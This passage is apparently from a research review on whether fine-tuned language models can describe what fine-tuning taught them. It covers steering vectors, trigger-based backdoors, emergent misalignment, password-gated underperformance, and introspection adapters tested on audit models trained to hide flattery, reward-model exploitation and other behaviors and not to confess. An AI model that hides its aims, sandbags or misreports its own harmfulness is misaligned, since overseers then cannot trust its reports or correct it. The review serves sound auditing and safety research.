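For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues also measured how well the teacher's vector could change the original model's preference. The size of this effect predicted which preferences would pass to the student, with a correlation of 0.75 in one model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the original model, and the student did not acquire the preference. In another experiment, the teacher's vector was random, and the student learned it but showed no recognizable trait. Apparently, training can install almost any direction, but the model's earlier training determines whether that direction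 produces a recognizable trait.

This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, because a reader could not infer a love of cats from the numbers, whereas the pairs in the function experiment do determine the function. The hypothesis also fits functions with large constants less easily. A model is unlikely to already have a direction for "add 883", so training would have to build one by combining others, such as one for addition and one for the number. Wang and colleagues report no results for functions of this kind.

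### Adapters that cannot describe what they learned

With adapters on every layer, Gemma was almost unable to describe functions or cities, but it could still describe its attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger adapters overfitted, matching the training documents in a way that did not extend to other questions. Their hypothesis explains what happens when a model learns the general concept during training, but it does not predict when this will occur.

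Atkinson and colleagues provide evidence that a model's ability to report what it learned depends on which layers are fine-tuned. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, to make choices for fictitious characters. With adapters on every layer, the model learned to choose well but could not report its preferences faithfully. Its reports were much better when only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers had adapters.

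In the reverse experiment, which froze the early layers and trained only the later ones, the correlation between reported and learned preferences was about zero or negative, depending on how many layers were frozen. A negative correlation means that the model tended to report the opposite of what it did. Having fewer trainable weights therefore does not explain the improvement.

The timing of accurate reports in the 32-billion-parameter model fits this. The team removed the adapter layer by layer from an early checkpoint that reported its preferences badly and a later one that reported them well. The later checkpoint lost its learned preferences five or six layers earlier in the stack, so training had moved the information to earlier layers.

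Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model describes its preferences with machinery it already has from pretraining, which can only use information that is available in early enough layers. This would also explain why single-layer adapters for 3x + 2 worked in the early and early-middle layers but not in the late ones. The training data doesn't reward storing information early, since a model can predict numbers or choices just as well when the information becomes available in later layers. The team does not know why the information eventually moves to earlier layers. In a Gemma 4 model that reported its preferences well, the team found the information in the same early location. Accurate reports did not lag behind choices in Gemma 4, but either developed along with them or never appeared, depending on the training settings.

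Something similar happened with Park's invented Atlantic cities. Park trained a simple decoder to read the coordinates of known cities from the model's activations, then applied it to the new ones. The decoder's errors were nearly ten times as large when the fine-tuning data included distances as when it did not. Fine-tuning had made the model represent the new cities differently from the others, even though it had learned to represent the others from the same kinds of questions. Adding distances to another kind of training question also made the model worse at using the new cities in other tasks. A model can therefore have a suitable general representation and still store a new fact outside it.

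### Different vectors with the same effect

Wang and colleagues built a naive steering vector for the codename "City 12345" by subtracting the model's activations for the codename from its average activations for "London". Adding this vector whenever the codename appeared worked well in early layers.

The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity to the naive ones, and a function's trained vector was no closer to its own naive vector than to those of other functions. Training a vector for the same function again from a different random start produced one that also had low similarity to the first, so there is evidently no single vector for a function such as 3x + 2.

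Most of the vectors were also unreadable. The team used the logit lens, which treats an internal vector as if it came from the end of the network and lists the words it would make most likely. For the model that always chose the safe option, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, along with "clarinet". But for Tokyo, the list contained fragments such as "teger" and "arrer", and nothing related to Japan.

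Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, show how such different vectors could do the same job. They studied vectors that make a model refuse requests and found that vectors from different methods, applied at the same layer, worked through interchangeable circuits. They could set 85 to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and keep most of its effect, and vectors from different methods shared some of the entries that mattered. Cosine similarity depends on every entry, so two vectors could share the few important ones and still look unrelated. They also found readable concepts in a vector after the attention blocks had transformed it, even when the original vector was unreadable.

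If the same is true of functions, a weaker form of the hypothesis could still be true, in which many different vectors activate the same concept in later layers. One could test this by adding two trained vectors for 3x + 2 separately and comparing the activations several layers later. Wang and colleagues do not report such a test, and until someone runs one, the main evidence that the vectors activate an existing concept is what the model can do with them.

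### A vector that redirects attention

A model can also learn a task from a steering vector without being able to report what it learned. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, a conditional behavior known as a backdoor. They added the same vector at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still reached nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the task. But when asked whether it had a backdoor, it did worse than before training, as did the models with adapters.

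The team explains the backdoor through attention. The last token produces a query, and the attention block brings in information from earlier tokens whose keys match it. The vector may change the query so that it matches the trigger, which happens to carry information that favors risk. Without the trigger, the changed query has nothing to match. When the team restored the original queries in all the layers that could use them, the backdoor stopped working.

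The refusal vectors worked differently. They lost only about 9% of their effect when Cheng and colleagues froze where the model directed its attention, so they mostly change what information attention carries. Therefore, even when fine-tuning amounts to one vector, that vector may not stand for a concept the model could name.

### Separate behaviors, separate directions

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reduced the adapter to the smallest possible size, rank 1 on a single layer. They tested three learned behaviors: taking risks, writing insecure code, and steering a conversation so the user says a secret word ("ring" or "spring"). Each score below is the share of answers in which the model described its behavior correctly.

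| Behavior | Large adapters on all layers | Rank-1 adapter on one layer | Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Eliciting "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Eliciting "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The small adapter nearly matched the large ones, although the team picked the best layer for each behavior after seeing the results. Because a rank-1 adapter has only one direction, extracting a single direction from it is weaker evidence than it was for Wang and colleagues. The directly trained vectors are better evidence. Unlike in the function experiment, the model could still describe what it had learned when every layer had an adapter.

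The team also tested whether there is a general direction for self-description. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, separately on risk and on insecure code and compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities between the vectors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Low similarity is weak evidence against a general direction, because Wang and colleagues found it even between vectors for the same function. The vectors also did not transfer, which is stronger evidence. A vector for insecure code produced correct descriptions of risk-taking only 10 or 11% of the time, and a vector for risk produced correct descriptions of insecure code about 20% of the time. Removing the part that each vector shared with the other also made little difference.

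The hypothesis of Wang and colleagues predicts separate directions, since each vector would represent its own subject, such as risk, and not self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead interprets the risk result as a sign that models' knowledge of their own tendencies comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But in one test question, the model must answer "risk" or "safety" in a single word. A vector that activates the concept of risk just before the answer could produce "risk" without the model examining itself. Asking the same model about another person's preferences would help distinguish the two explanations.

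### Full fine-tuning

Nearly all this evidence comes from LoRA adapters or single vectors, and a method that restricts training to a few directions may favor simple solutions. Blank and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning, which changes all the original weights. The student still learned the teacher's vector, but more weakly and less consistently, and it picked up the teacher's preferences from unrelated numbers only with low-rank training. The result also depended on the optimizer, the procedure that uses errors to update the weights. The student picked up the preferences with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, where a few weights with very large gradients obscured the signal.

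*Subliminal Steering* (2026) found fewer restrictions. The researchers applied a steering vector to the teacher instead of giving it an instruction, and the student picked up the trait even under full fine-tuning. This kind of learning is therefore not merely a product of low-rank adapters. The student also picked up the trait with plain gradient descent, after a long enough search for suitable settings. The student's shift was broadly in the same direction as the teacher's vector.

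Neither study fine-tuned a model on a hidden function. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-3.5 defined the functions x − 1 and x + 883 by adding a vector at each codename.

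## Describing a learned behavior or choice rule

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a rule for making choices. The input is a situation, such as a pair of apartments, and the output is the option the model picks. To state the rule, the model has to describe its own behavior, either in words such as "risk-seeking" or as a list of numbers.

### Risky and safe choices

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one, such as a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller but certain reward. The training data do not label either option as risky, according to Wang and colleagues, who repeated the experiment. Betley and colleagues then asked the models about themselves. In one question, which appears in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they asked how the model would describe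 its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and it answered "Risk-seeking".

Some models learned to seek risk and others to avoid it. Comparing the two groups is a useful control, because if models called themselves risk-takers regardless of their training, the risk-averse ones would describe themselves incorrectly. As in the function experiment, the prompts contained no examples from the training data.

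The perfect score for risk that Bozoukov and colleagues reported came partly from easy questions, such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which a model picking one of the two words at random would get right half the time. They give no scores for the model before fine-tuning, but it probably didn't answer "risk" by default, since their vector for insecure code rarely produced that answer.

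The other two behaviors that Bozoukov and colleagues took from Betley and colleagues are harder to describe. One is writing insecure code. The other is playing Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. The model must not say the word itself, and it loses if the user guesses it.

In the game, the model has to report a goal. One question lists ten words, including "ring", and asks which one the model wants the user to say. Another asks for a dictionary definition of the word without giving a list. A third tells the model that the user said "Ring" and asks how it feels, so the question itself contains the word. The scores for this game average results from questions of very different difficulty.

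### Behaviors that depend on a trigger

To describe a backdoor fully, a model has to report that a trigger exists and what the trigger is. Both are difficult for models, and Gemma became worse at reporting that a trigger exists after Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor into it.

The Reversal Curse makes it hard for a model to name its trigger, because the trigger comes before the behavior in training, while the question gives the behavior and asks for the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Poisoned to Aware* that two ordinary fine-tuned models never named their triggers. They also found that adding reversed examples to the training data barely helped, although Betley and colleagues had succeeded with this method on larger models.

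Even where reversed examples work, the result is less surprising, because these examples train the model to produce text containing the trigger when given the behavior, which is close to what it must do to answer the question.

### One hundred sets of weights

Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini much more to learn than a rule of always taking the risky option. They invented 100 choosers, most with names from fiction, and gave each one a different kind of product to choose between. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. For each product, the two options always differ on the same five attributes, which for a condo include its size and ceiling height.

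Each character has five target weights, which Plunkett and colleagues drew at random from between −100 and 100. A positive weight means that the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means less. The character scores each option by the sum

w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅,

where w₁ to w₅ are the weights and o₁ to o₅ are the option's values on the five attributes, rescaled so that attributes with different units are comparable. The character picks the option with the higher score.

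The training data consisted of 50 choices for each character, or 5,000 in total. Each example showed two options and the letter of the one the character preferred, and no example contained a weight. A single choice shows only which of two sums is larger, so the model has to combine many choices to learn five weights, just as it has to combine many flips to learn the bias of a coin.

Random weights also prevent the model from relying on common sense. Most people would like a large condo with high ceilings, but Macbeth is as likely to want a small one with low ceilings.

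### Estimating the weights a model uses

After fine-tuning, Plunkett and colleagues had each model make 50 new choices for each character, every one in a separate prompt. They estimated the learned weights from these choices with logistic regression, a statistical method that measures how strongly several factors affect a choice between two outcomes. Apart from a constant, the model is

log(P(A)/P(B)) = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄ + β₅d₅.

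P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each option, and each d is the difference between A and B on one attribute, divided by that attribute's range. The regression finds the values of β that best fit the choices. If β₁ is large and positive, a higher value on the first attribute makes the model much more likely to choose an option.

The learned weights correlated with the target weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely learned to choose as the characters would.

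Plunkett and colleagues then showed each model ten more pairs of options per character and told it to report how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without giving its decision. They averaged the ten reports. The model made its choices and reported its weights in separate prompts, so it could not work out the weights by looking back at its choices.

### A worked example

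The numbers in this example are invented. A character is choosing between two condos. The table gives each condo's values on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by the three sets of weights.

| Attribute | Condo A | Condo B | Target weight | Learned weight | Reported weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.3 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Ceiling height | 0.5 | 0.2 | −60 | −20 | 40 |
| Natural light | 0.2 | 0.8 | 90 | 30 | −50 |
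| Quiet | 0.7 | 0.1 | −100 | −90 | −40 |
| Walkability | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

With the target weights, A scores 36 − 30 + 18 − 70 + 8 = −38 and B scores 12 − 12 + 72 − 10 + 12 = 74, so the character picks B. With the learned weights, A scores 16 and B scores 62, so the model also picks B.

The learned weights have a correlation of .85 with the target weights and .54 with the reported ones, almost the same as the figures for GPT-4o. The report has the correct signs for size (positive) and quietness (negative), but the wrong signs for ceiling height and natural light. With the reported weights, A scores 57 and B scores 3, so someone who relied on the report would confidently predict the wrong choice.

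### How accurate the reports were

Across all 100 characters and 500 attributes, the reported weights correlated with the learned ones at .54 for GPT-4o (95% interval .47 to .62) and .50 for GPT-4o-mini (95% interval .42 to .59).

Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in the learned weights that a straight line based on the reported weights would account for. This is about 29% for GPT-4o (.54² = .29) and 25% for GPT-4o-mini. As a rough guide, if both sets of weights followed bell curves centered on zero, a correlation of .54 would mean that the reports had the right sign about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guesses.

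The correlation can make the reports look more accurate than they are, because it measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. A model that reported exactly half of every weight would still score 1. Regression error can make the reports look less accurate. Fifty choices give only an approximate estimate of five weights, which lowers the correlation even if the model reports its true weights.

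Plunkett and colleagues also had to rule out a subtler form of guessing, in which a model bases its reports on common sense. A model that learns the random target weights imperfectly may keep some of its original preferences, such as favoring large condos. If common sense shapes both its choices and its reports, the two will partly agree even if the model can't report anything it learned in fine-tuning.

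To test for this, they asked the original models for their weights and compared the answers with the weights the fine-tuned models had learned. The correlation was .10 for GPT-4o and −.01 for GPT-4o-mini, so leftover common sense explains little of the agreement. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), a review of such experiments, calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but argues that a model could report its weights by recalling a stored fact about itself, without monitoring how it decides.

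### Repeats on open models

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All five learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between learned and target weights. But only the largest model showed signs of learning to report its new preferences.

The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations between their reports and their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues do not know why.

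More training examples alone do not make the reports accurate. The 32-billion-parameter model still reported its preferences poorly at the early checkpoint, when it had been trained on roughly 320 choices per character. GPT-4o's reports were more accurate, although it had been trained on only 50 per character, each repeated three times. The comparison is loose, because Atkinson and colleagues averaged a separate correlation for each character and trained an adapter with different settings, but it suggests that the ability depends heavily on the model or the training method.

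Gemma 4's results split just as sharply. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 configurations across two model sizes. Some runs of the 31-billion-parameter model combined good choices (a correlation of at least 0.9) with accurate reports (at least 0.8). In every other run that learned to choose well, the correlation between reports and choices was 0.3 or lower.

### Practice at reporting

In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report their weights. They fine-tuned the models, which had already learned the characters' preferences, on correct reports for 50 of the 100 characters, one example each. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

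The correlation between reported and learned weights rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini, so the shared variance roughly doubled, to about 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in studies of people reporting their own weights is about .80.

The models could not have improved by memorizing the answers, because the test characters had different weights and products. Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models to report the target weights rather than the learned ones, because the differences between the two may reflect common sense. Training on the learned weights might have improved the models' reports simply by teaching them to add common-sense preferences.

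The training may have helped partly by clarifying the question. The prompt asks how "heavily" the model weighted each attribute, which a model could take to mean how important the attribute was. If it strongly prefers a low price, it might report +80 when the correct answer is −80. Fifty correct examples, many with negative weights, would clear up this misunderstanding without giving the model better access to its preferences. Comparing the reported and correct weights without their signs would show how much of the gain comes from this.

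### Preferences that nobody fine-tuned

The third experiment tested whether practice at reporting also helps a model report preferences it already has. Plunkett and colleagues introduced 100 characters who were not in the fine-tuning data and who made new kinds of choices. When the model picks a cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, it can use only its existing assumptions about what he would like. The researchers estimated the weights behind these choices from 100 decisions per character.

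| Correlation between reports and choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned preferences, before practice | .54 | .50 |
| Fine-tuned preferences, after practice | .74 | .75 |
| Existing preferences, before practice | .46 | .40 |
| Existing preferences, after practice | .71 | .70 |

The improvement carried over almost completely, so the models had learned something more general than how to report fine-tuned weights. But the absolute figures for existing preferences are harder to interpret, because the models may have relied on common sense. A model that expects people to like cheap, healthy cereal can use that expectation both to choose a cereal and to describe the choice. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this explanation for why all their Qwen3 models except the smallest could describe their choices better than chance before any fine-tuning on preferences.

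Practice on random weights cannot have taught the models more common sense, so something else must explain the gain. The models may have better access to their preferences, or they may interpret the scale and negative weights more accurately, which would also carry over to new characters.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used a control for this problem. They asked 12 models to predict their own behavior in nine sets of tests, such as how often they would give up a correct answer when a user disagreed. They also asked the models the same questions about capable AI agents in general. If a model has special knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behavior better than its answers about AI in general.

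The models' predictions about themselves matched their measured behavior less closely than their answers about AI in general did. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation with their behavior was 0.04 for predictions about themselves and 0.16 for answers about AI in general. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlations rose to 0.24 and 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar also used the other models' answers about themselves to predict a model's behavior. The correlation was 0.35, higher than for the model's own answers. Models described themselves more favorably than they described AI in general.

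Training helped less here than it did for Plunkett and colleagues. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behavior could improve its predictions of that behavior, but the gains did not extend broadly to other behaviors. The training also changed the behavior, so the model was partly describing its behavior before the training.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Common sense is a good guide to which cereal a character would choose, but a poor guide to how often a particular model gives in to pressure. Blandfort and Pawar also tested ordinary habits, which may come from many parts of a model's training, whereas Macbeth's preferences come from a single consistent set of examples. The fine-tuned weights are stronger evidence that models can state what they have learned, because common sense is almost no help in guessing them.

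### Inferring a persona from scattered traits

A model may also treat its training examples as evidence of what kind of character it is, and then act like that character in other ways. In an experiment that Terry (2026) cites in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Betley and colleagues (2025, *Weird Generalization*) trained a model to answer with bird names from the 19th century. Although the training data covered only birds, the model then behaved in general as if it were living in the 19th century. Being from that period would explain all of the answers it was trained to give.

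Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can name the character that its behavior matches. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 300 questions and answers about each of three invented chatbots. Pangolin, which comes from the experiment by Berglund and colleagues, speaks German. Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The data described these habits but contained no examples of them.

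The prompt then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked what it was called and how it behaves. After one or more German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It also did so 49% of the time without any replies, so much of the 84% reflects a habit of giving that name. GPT-4o could not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o-mini failed on all three. Both models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot.

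In a second test, Imran and colleagues put the examples into training as well. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies that never mentioned Axolotl and used more words beginning with vowels each round. A model previously trained on the chatbot descriptions began 50% of its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model without that training took all seven to reach the same level.

The first of these models also called itself Axolotl more often in the early rounds, which suggests that it had linked its new habit to the description. The rate peaked after the second round, then mostly declined, and was below its starting level by the sixth, even though the model's behavior kept moving closer to Axolotl's. Imran and colleagues suggest that later training may have made the model forget the descriptions.

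Terry tested a less direct link between a trait and a persona by fine-tuning one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name favorite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. Terry predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal. Each model then rated its support for nine political positions, parties and institutions from 0 to 9.

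The models' answers changed, but not as Terry had predicted. The original model gave the same rating almost every time on eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned models spread their answers more widely. The Southern and coastal models mostly resembled each other. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion more.

Since the two sets of teams had similar effects, the region probably mattered little. The original model usually denies having opinions, and Terry suggests that training on either set may simply have made it express some. The training may also have made the models less coherent. When Terry asked the Southern model why it had rated its support for gay marriage at 1, one of its explanations was that marriage equality is a basic human right. A third model, trained on teams from across the country, would help separate these effects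 from any influence of the region.

### Models that learned to be harmful

The clearest cases of a model taking on a broader character involve emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave harmfully in general. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such models can accurately describe their changed behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, then tried to reverse the misalignment by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

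They measured harmfulness with 320 provocative prompts, using the worst of ten replies to each. For the self-ratings, they asked each model in several ways whether it was, for example, harmless or harmful. The table shows averages over the three sizes, and both scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Stage of training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.07 | 0.04 |
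| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Self-ratings rose and fell with harmfulness across the 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.79. But after training on correct trivia answers, self-ratings fell much further than harmfulness did. Someone who relied on the self-ratings would think this training had almost fixed the models, although the smaller ones still gave many harmful replies.

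Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a larger failure. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system. They counted a question as having a harmful reply if at least one of ten replies was harmful.

Models trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports or bad medical advice chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time, which fits their behavior. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice chose the aligned description every time, even though they gave harmful replies to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

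The second group also failed to recognize its own harmful replies. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model one of its replies next to an alternative and asked which it was more likely to write. The model trained on insecure code picked its own reply 97% of the time when the reply was harmless, but only 14% when it was very harmful.

This model contrasts with the related Qwen model that Bozoukov and colleagues trained on insecure code, which usually correctly described its code as insecure. A model may be able to report the narrow habit it was trained on but not the wider behavior that comes with it. The two studies used different versions of Qwen and different questions, so confirming this would require testing both abilities in one model.

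Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the models that describe themselves correctly may do so without examining their own behavior. If fine-tuning makes a model act like a malicious assistant, it may call itself misaligned because such a character would say so. In the other models, fine-tuning may have changed how they act but not how they describe themselves. A preliminary analysis of the models' activations supports this, since the directions that track harmful behavior and self-rating were almost at right angles in every model.

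## Training models to report what fine-tuning taught them

A model that can choose correctly between "risk" and "safety" when asked about itself may still do badly on an open question. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, gave copies of Qwen3 one unusual habit each and asked them, for example, whether they had any peculiarities that might influence their answers. At all three sizes tested, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, fewer than 10% of the answers described the habit correctly, and the larger models did no better than the smallest.

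Such reports are of little use to an auditor, and since 2025 several teams have trained models to give better ones. Plunkett and colleagues had already improved reports through training, but they trained and tested the same fine-tuned model. The newer methods train a reporter once, then attach it to fine-tuned models that were not used in its training.

### One adapter for many models

To train models to report what fine-tuning taught them, researchers need fine-tuned models paired with correct descriptions of what changed. For most models, nobody knows the correct description. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, solved this by choosing the description first. For the description "Harry Potter", for example, they told a language model to work references to Harry Potter into its replies, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model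 on those replies without the instruction.

They make thousands of copies this way and train a single LoRA adapter on all of them. At each step, they attach the adapter to a copy, ask "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust the adapter, but not the copy's own weights, to make the right answer more likely. The question and the adapter are the same for every copy, so only the effects of fine-tuning can determine whether the answer should be "Harry Potter" or "the NBA".

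In the main test, each of 4,760 copies had a topic that it brought up only after a secret trigger, a "SEP code" beginning with three particular digits. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. For Qwen3-4B, answers with the adapter averaged 4.76, even though the questions did not include the trigger. Without the adapter, the copies scored 1.21 on the same question. Guessing the topic from a copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

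Another experiment comes closer to inferring a latent. Each copy learned from 100 news stories that all expanded on one headline, and no story stated the headline in a single sentence. The adapter then had to make the copy produce the headline, and it averaged 4.22. But each story contained the substance of the headline, so this task is more like summarizing than working out a function from pairs that each contain little information about it.

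Neither adapter helped with the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the headline adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as using no adapter. Each had learned to bring out one kind of fact rather than to report whatever fine-tuning had taught.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the trigger's three digits. It failed on all 100 test copies for each of the five models. They suggest that naming a topic is easier because the model only has to start behaving as it would after the trigger. To name the trigger, the model has to work out which input would set off the behavior, and a network that can recognize the digits may be unable to produce them. The Reversal Curse would also predict this failure.

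### A wider range of behaviors

Shenoy and colleagues extended the method to larger models and many more kinds of behavior. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and made 682 training datasets for copies with known behaviors.

| Kind of behavior | Copies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirk | 100 | Mentions tidal pools whatever the subject |
| Rare quirk | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
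| Backdoor | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Simple rule for choosing | 98 | Always buys the cheapest home |
| Harmful role | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign role | 100 | Acts as a safety-minded medical expert |
| Harmful habit mixed with harmless ones | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence |
| Deliberate underperformance | 28 | Answers math questions correctly only with a password |

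The main adapter used the first six kinds. Training minimizes the loss

L(A) = −𝔼[log p(y | x; M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A)].

M is the original model, Δᵢ is the frozen adapter that gives copy i its behavior, and A is the introspection adapter, the only part that training changes. The symbol ⊕ means attaching an adapter. The question is x, the correct description is y, and 𝔼 is the average over copies and questions. The loss is zero if the model always gives the correct description a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls.

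The "correct" description y is the behavior the team intended, which may differ from what the copy learned. Some copies with rare quirks never showed them in the team's tests. The team kept these copies because removing them made little difference to the results, so training rewarded the adapter for attributing quirks to models that did not show them. The adapter learned to state what the report calls the target when discussing functions, rather than the learned behavior.

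### Training against invented reports

After this training, the adapter still invented behaviors. To reduce this, Shenoy and colleagues added a stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

They held out 10% of the behaviors from the earlier training and had the adapter describe the model copies with those behaviors. A language model scored each description from 1 to 10 against the true behavior. They then paired preferred descriptions, which had to score at least 7, with rejected ones that scored at least 2 points lower. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviors, so the adapter learned to reject plausible descriptions of the wrong model.

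This DPO stage raised the share of correct descriptions on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behavior. The team thinks it works by suppressing invented reports. However, without DPO, adapters trained on only 40% of the behaviors in the first stage did almost as well as those trained on all of them. The team therefore suggests that DPO may help partly by replacing first-stage training that adds little.

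### How often the reports were right

The hardest large test used *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring a country's interests. Their makers also trained them not to confess. An AI agent questions each model using one or more auditing tools, then makes ten guesses about its behavior and succeeds if any of them is right.

With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internals. The lead is modest, and the score depends partly on how well the agent uses the adapter's reports. Without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models, but an auditor would still have to tell the correct reports from the incorrect ones.

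De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues (2026) later beat the previous best results on this benchmark with *LoRAcles*, language models that take a LoRA adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. LoRAcles were also the first to have some success at naming triggers that depend on the meaning of a prompt.

Shenoy and colleagues measured how model size affected accuracy on new behaviors of the kinds used in training. With adapters that had not gone through the preference stage, the share of correct answers rose from 37.7% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 77.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Larger models therefore benefited more from the adapter, even though they were no better than smaller ones at describing themselves without it.

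Training on more kinds of behavior helped less with unfamiliar behaviors than with familiar ones. Going from one kind to seven raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 20.5% to 64.4% on new examples of the kinds in the training set. On the benchmark's models, whose behaviors were truly unfamiliar, the share of correct answers at this size rose from 1.9% with one kind to 10.0% with five, then stopped improving.

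The grading was also generous. If a model gives very long answers when short ones would do, the grading instructions allow it to report "I have issues with response length" without specifying whether they are too long or too short. By that standard, "it adds a number" might pass as a description of x + 14, so the 77.3% cannot be compared with GPT-3.5's 43% on free-form definitions.

### Where the information comes from

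An adapter could add a new ability to a model or bring out one the model already has. To find out how much an adapter needs to contribute, Shenoy and colleagues trained much smaller ones on Qwen3-14B. A rank-1 adapter on one layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding a single constant vector at one layer raised the share of correct reports to 2.38 times the share with no adapter.

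The same vector went into every copy, so the information about their different behaviors must have come from the copies themselves. This supports the team's view that the adapter mostly draws out what a model can already represent. But 2.38 times a low rate is still low, and larger adapters may do some of the interpretation.

Performance also depended on the position of a small adapter, improving from the early layers to the middle ones and then dropping. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that accurate reports need learned preferences to be available early enough for later layers to put them into words.

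### Sixteen habits without the aim

A test by Shenoy and colleagues bears directly on whether a model can report the structure behind its behavior. They tested a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 habits that all serve one hidden aim, which is to get high scores from a reward model. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, in place of human judges, and its scores have biases that a model can learn to exploit. The makers of this Llama version had also trained it to conceal its aim.

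Shenoy and colleagues asked the model 100 general questions about its behavior. Without the adapter, its answers disclosed 2 of the 52 habits. With the adapter, they disclosed 16, including one that the model's makers had never directly trained. But none of the answers disclosed that the model was trying to get high scores from a reward model. Shenoy and colleagues describe this aim as less salient than the habits, which they call symptoms.

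For a function, the equivalent would be a model that could list f(6) = 20 and f(7) = 21 but never state the rule "x + 14". Each statement would be true, but to predict the output for a new input, a reader would have to find the rule without the model's help. An auditor with the list of 16 habits is in the same position and would have to infer what the model would do in any situation the list doesn't cover.

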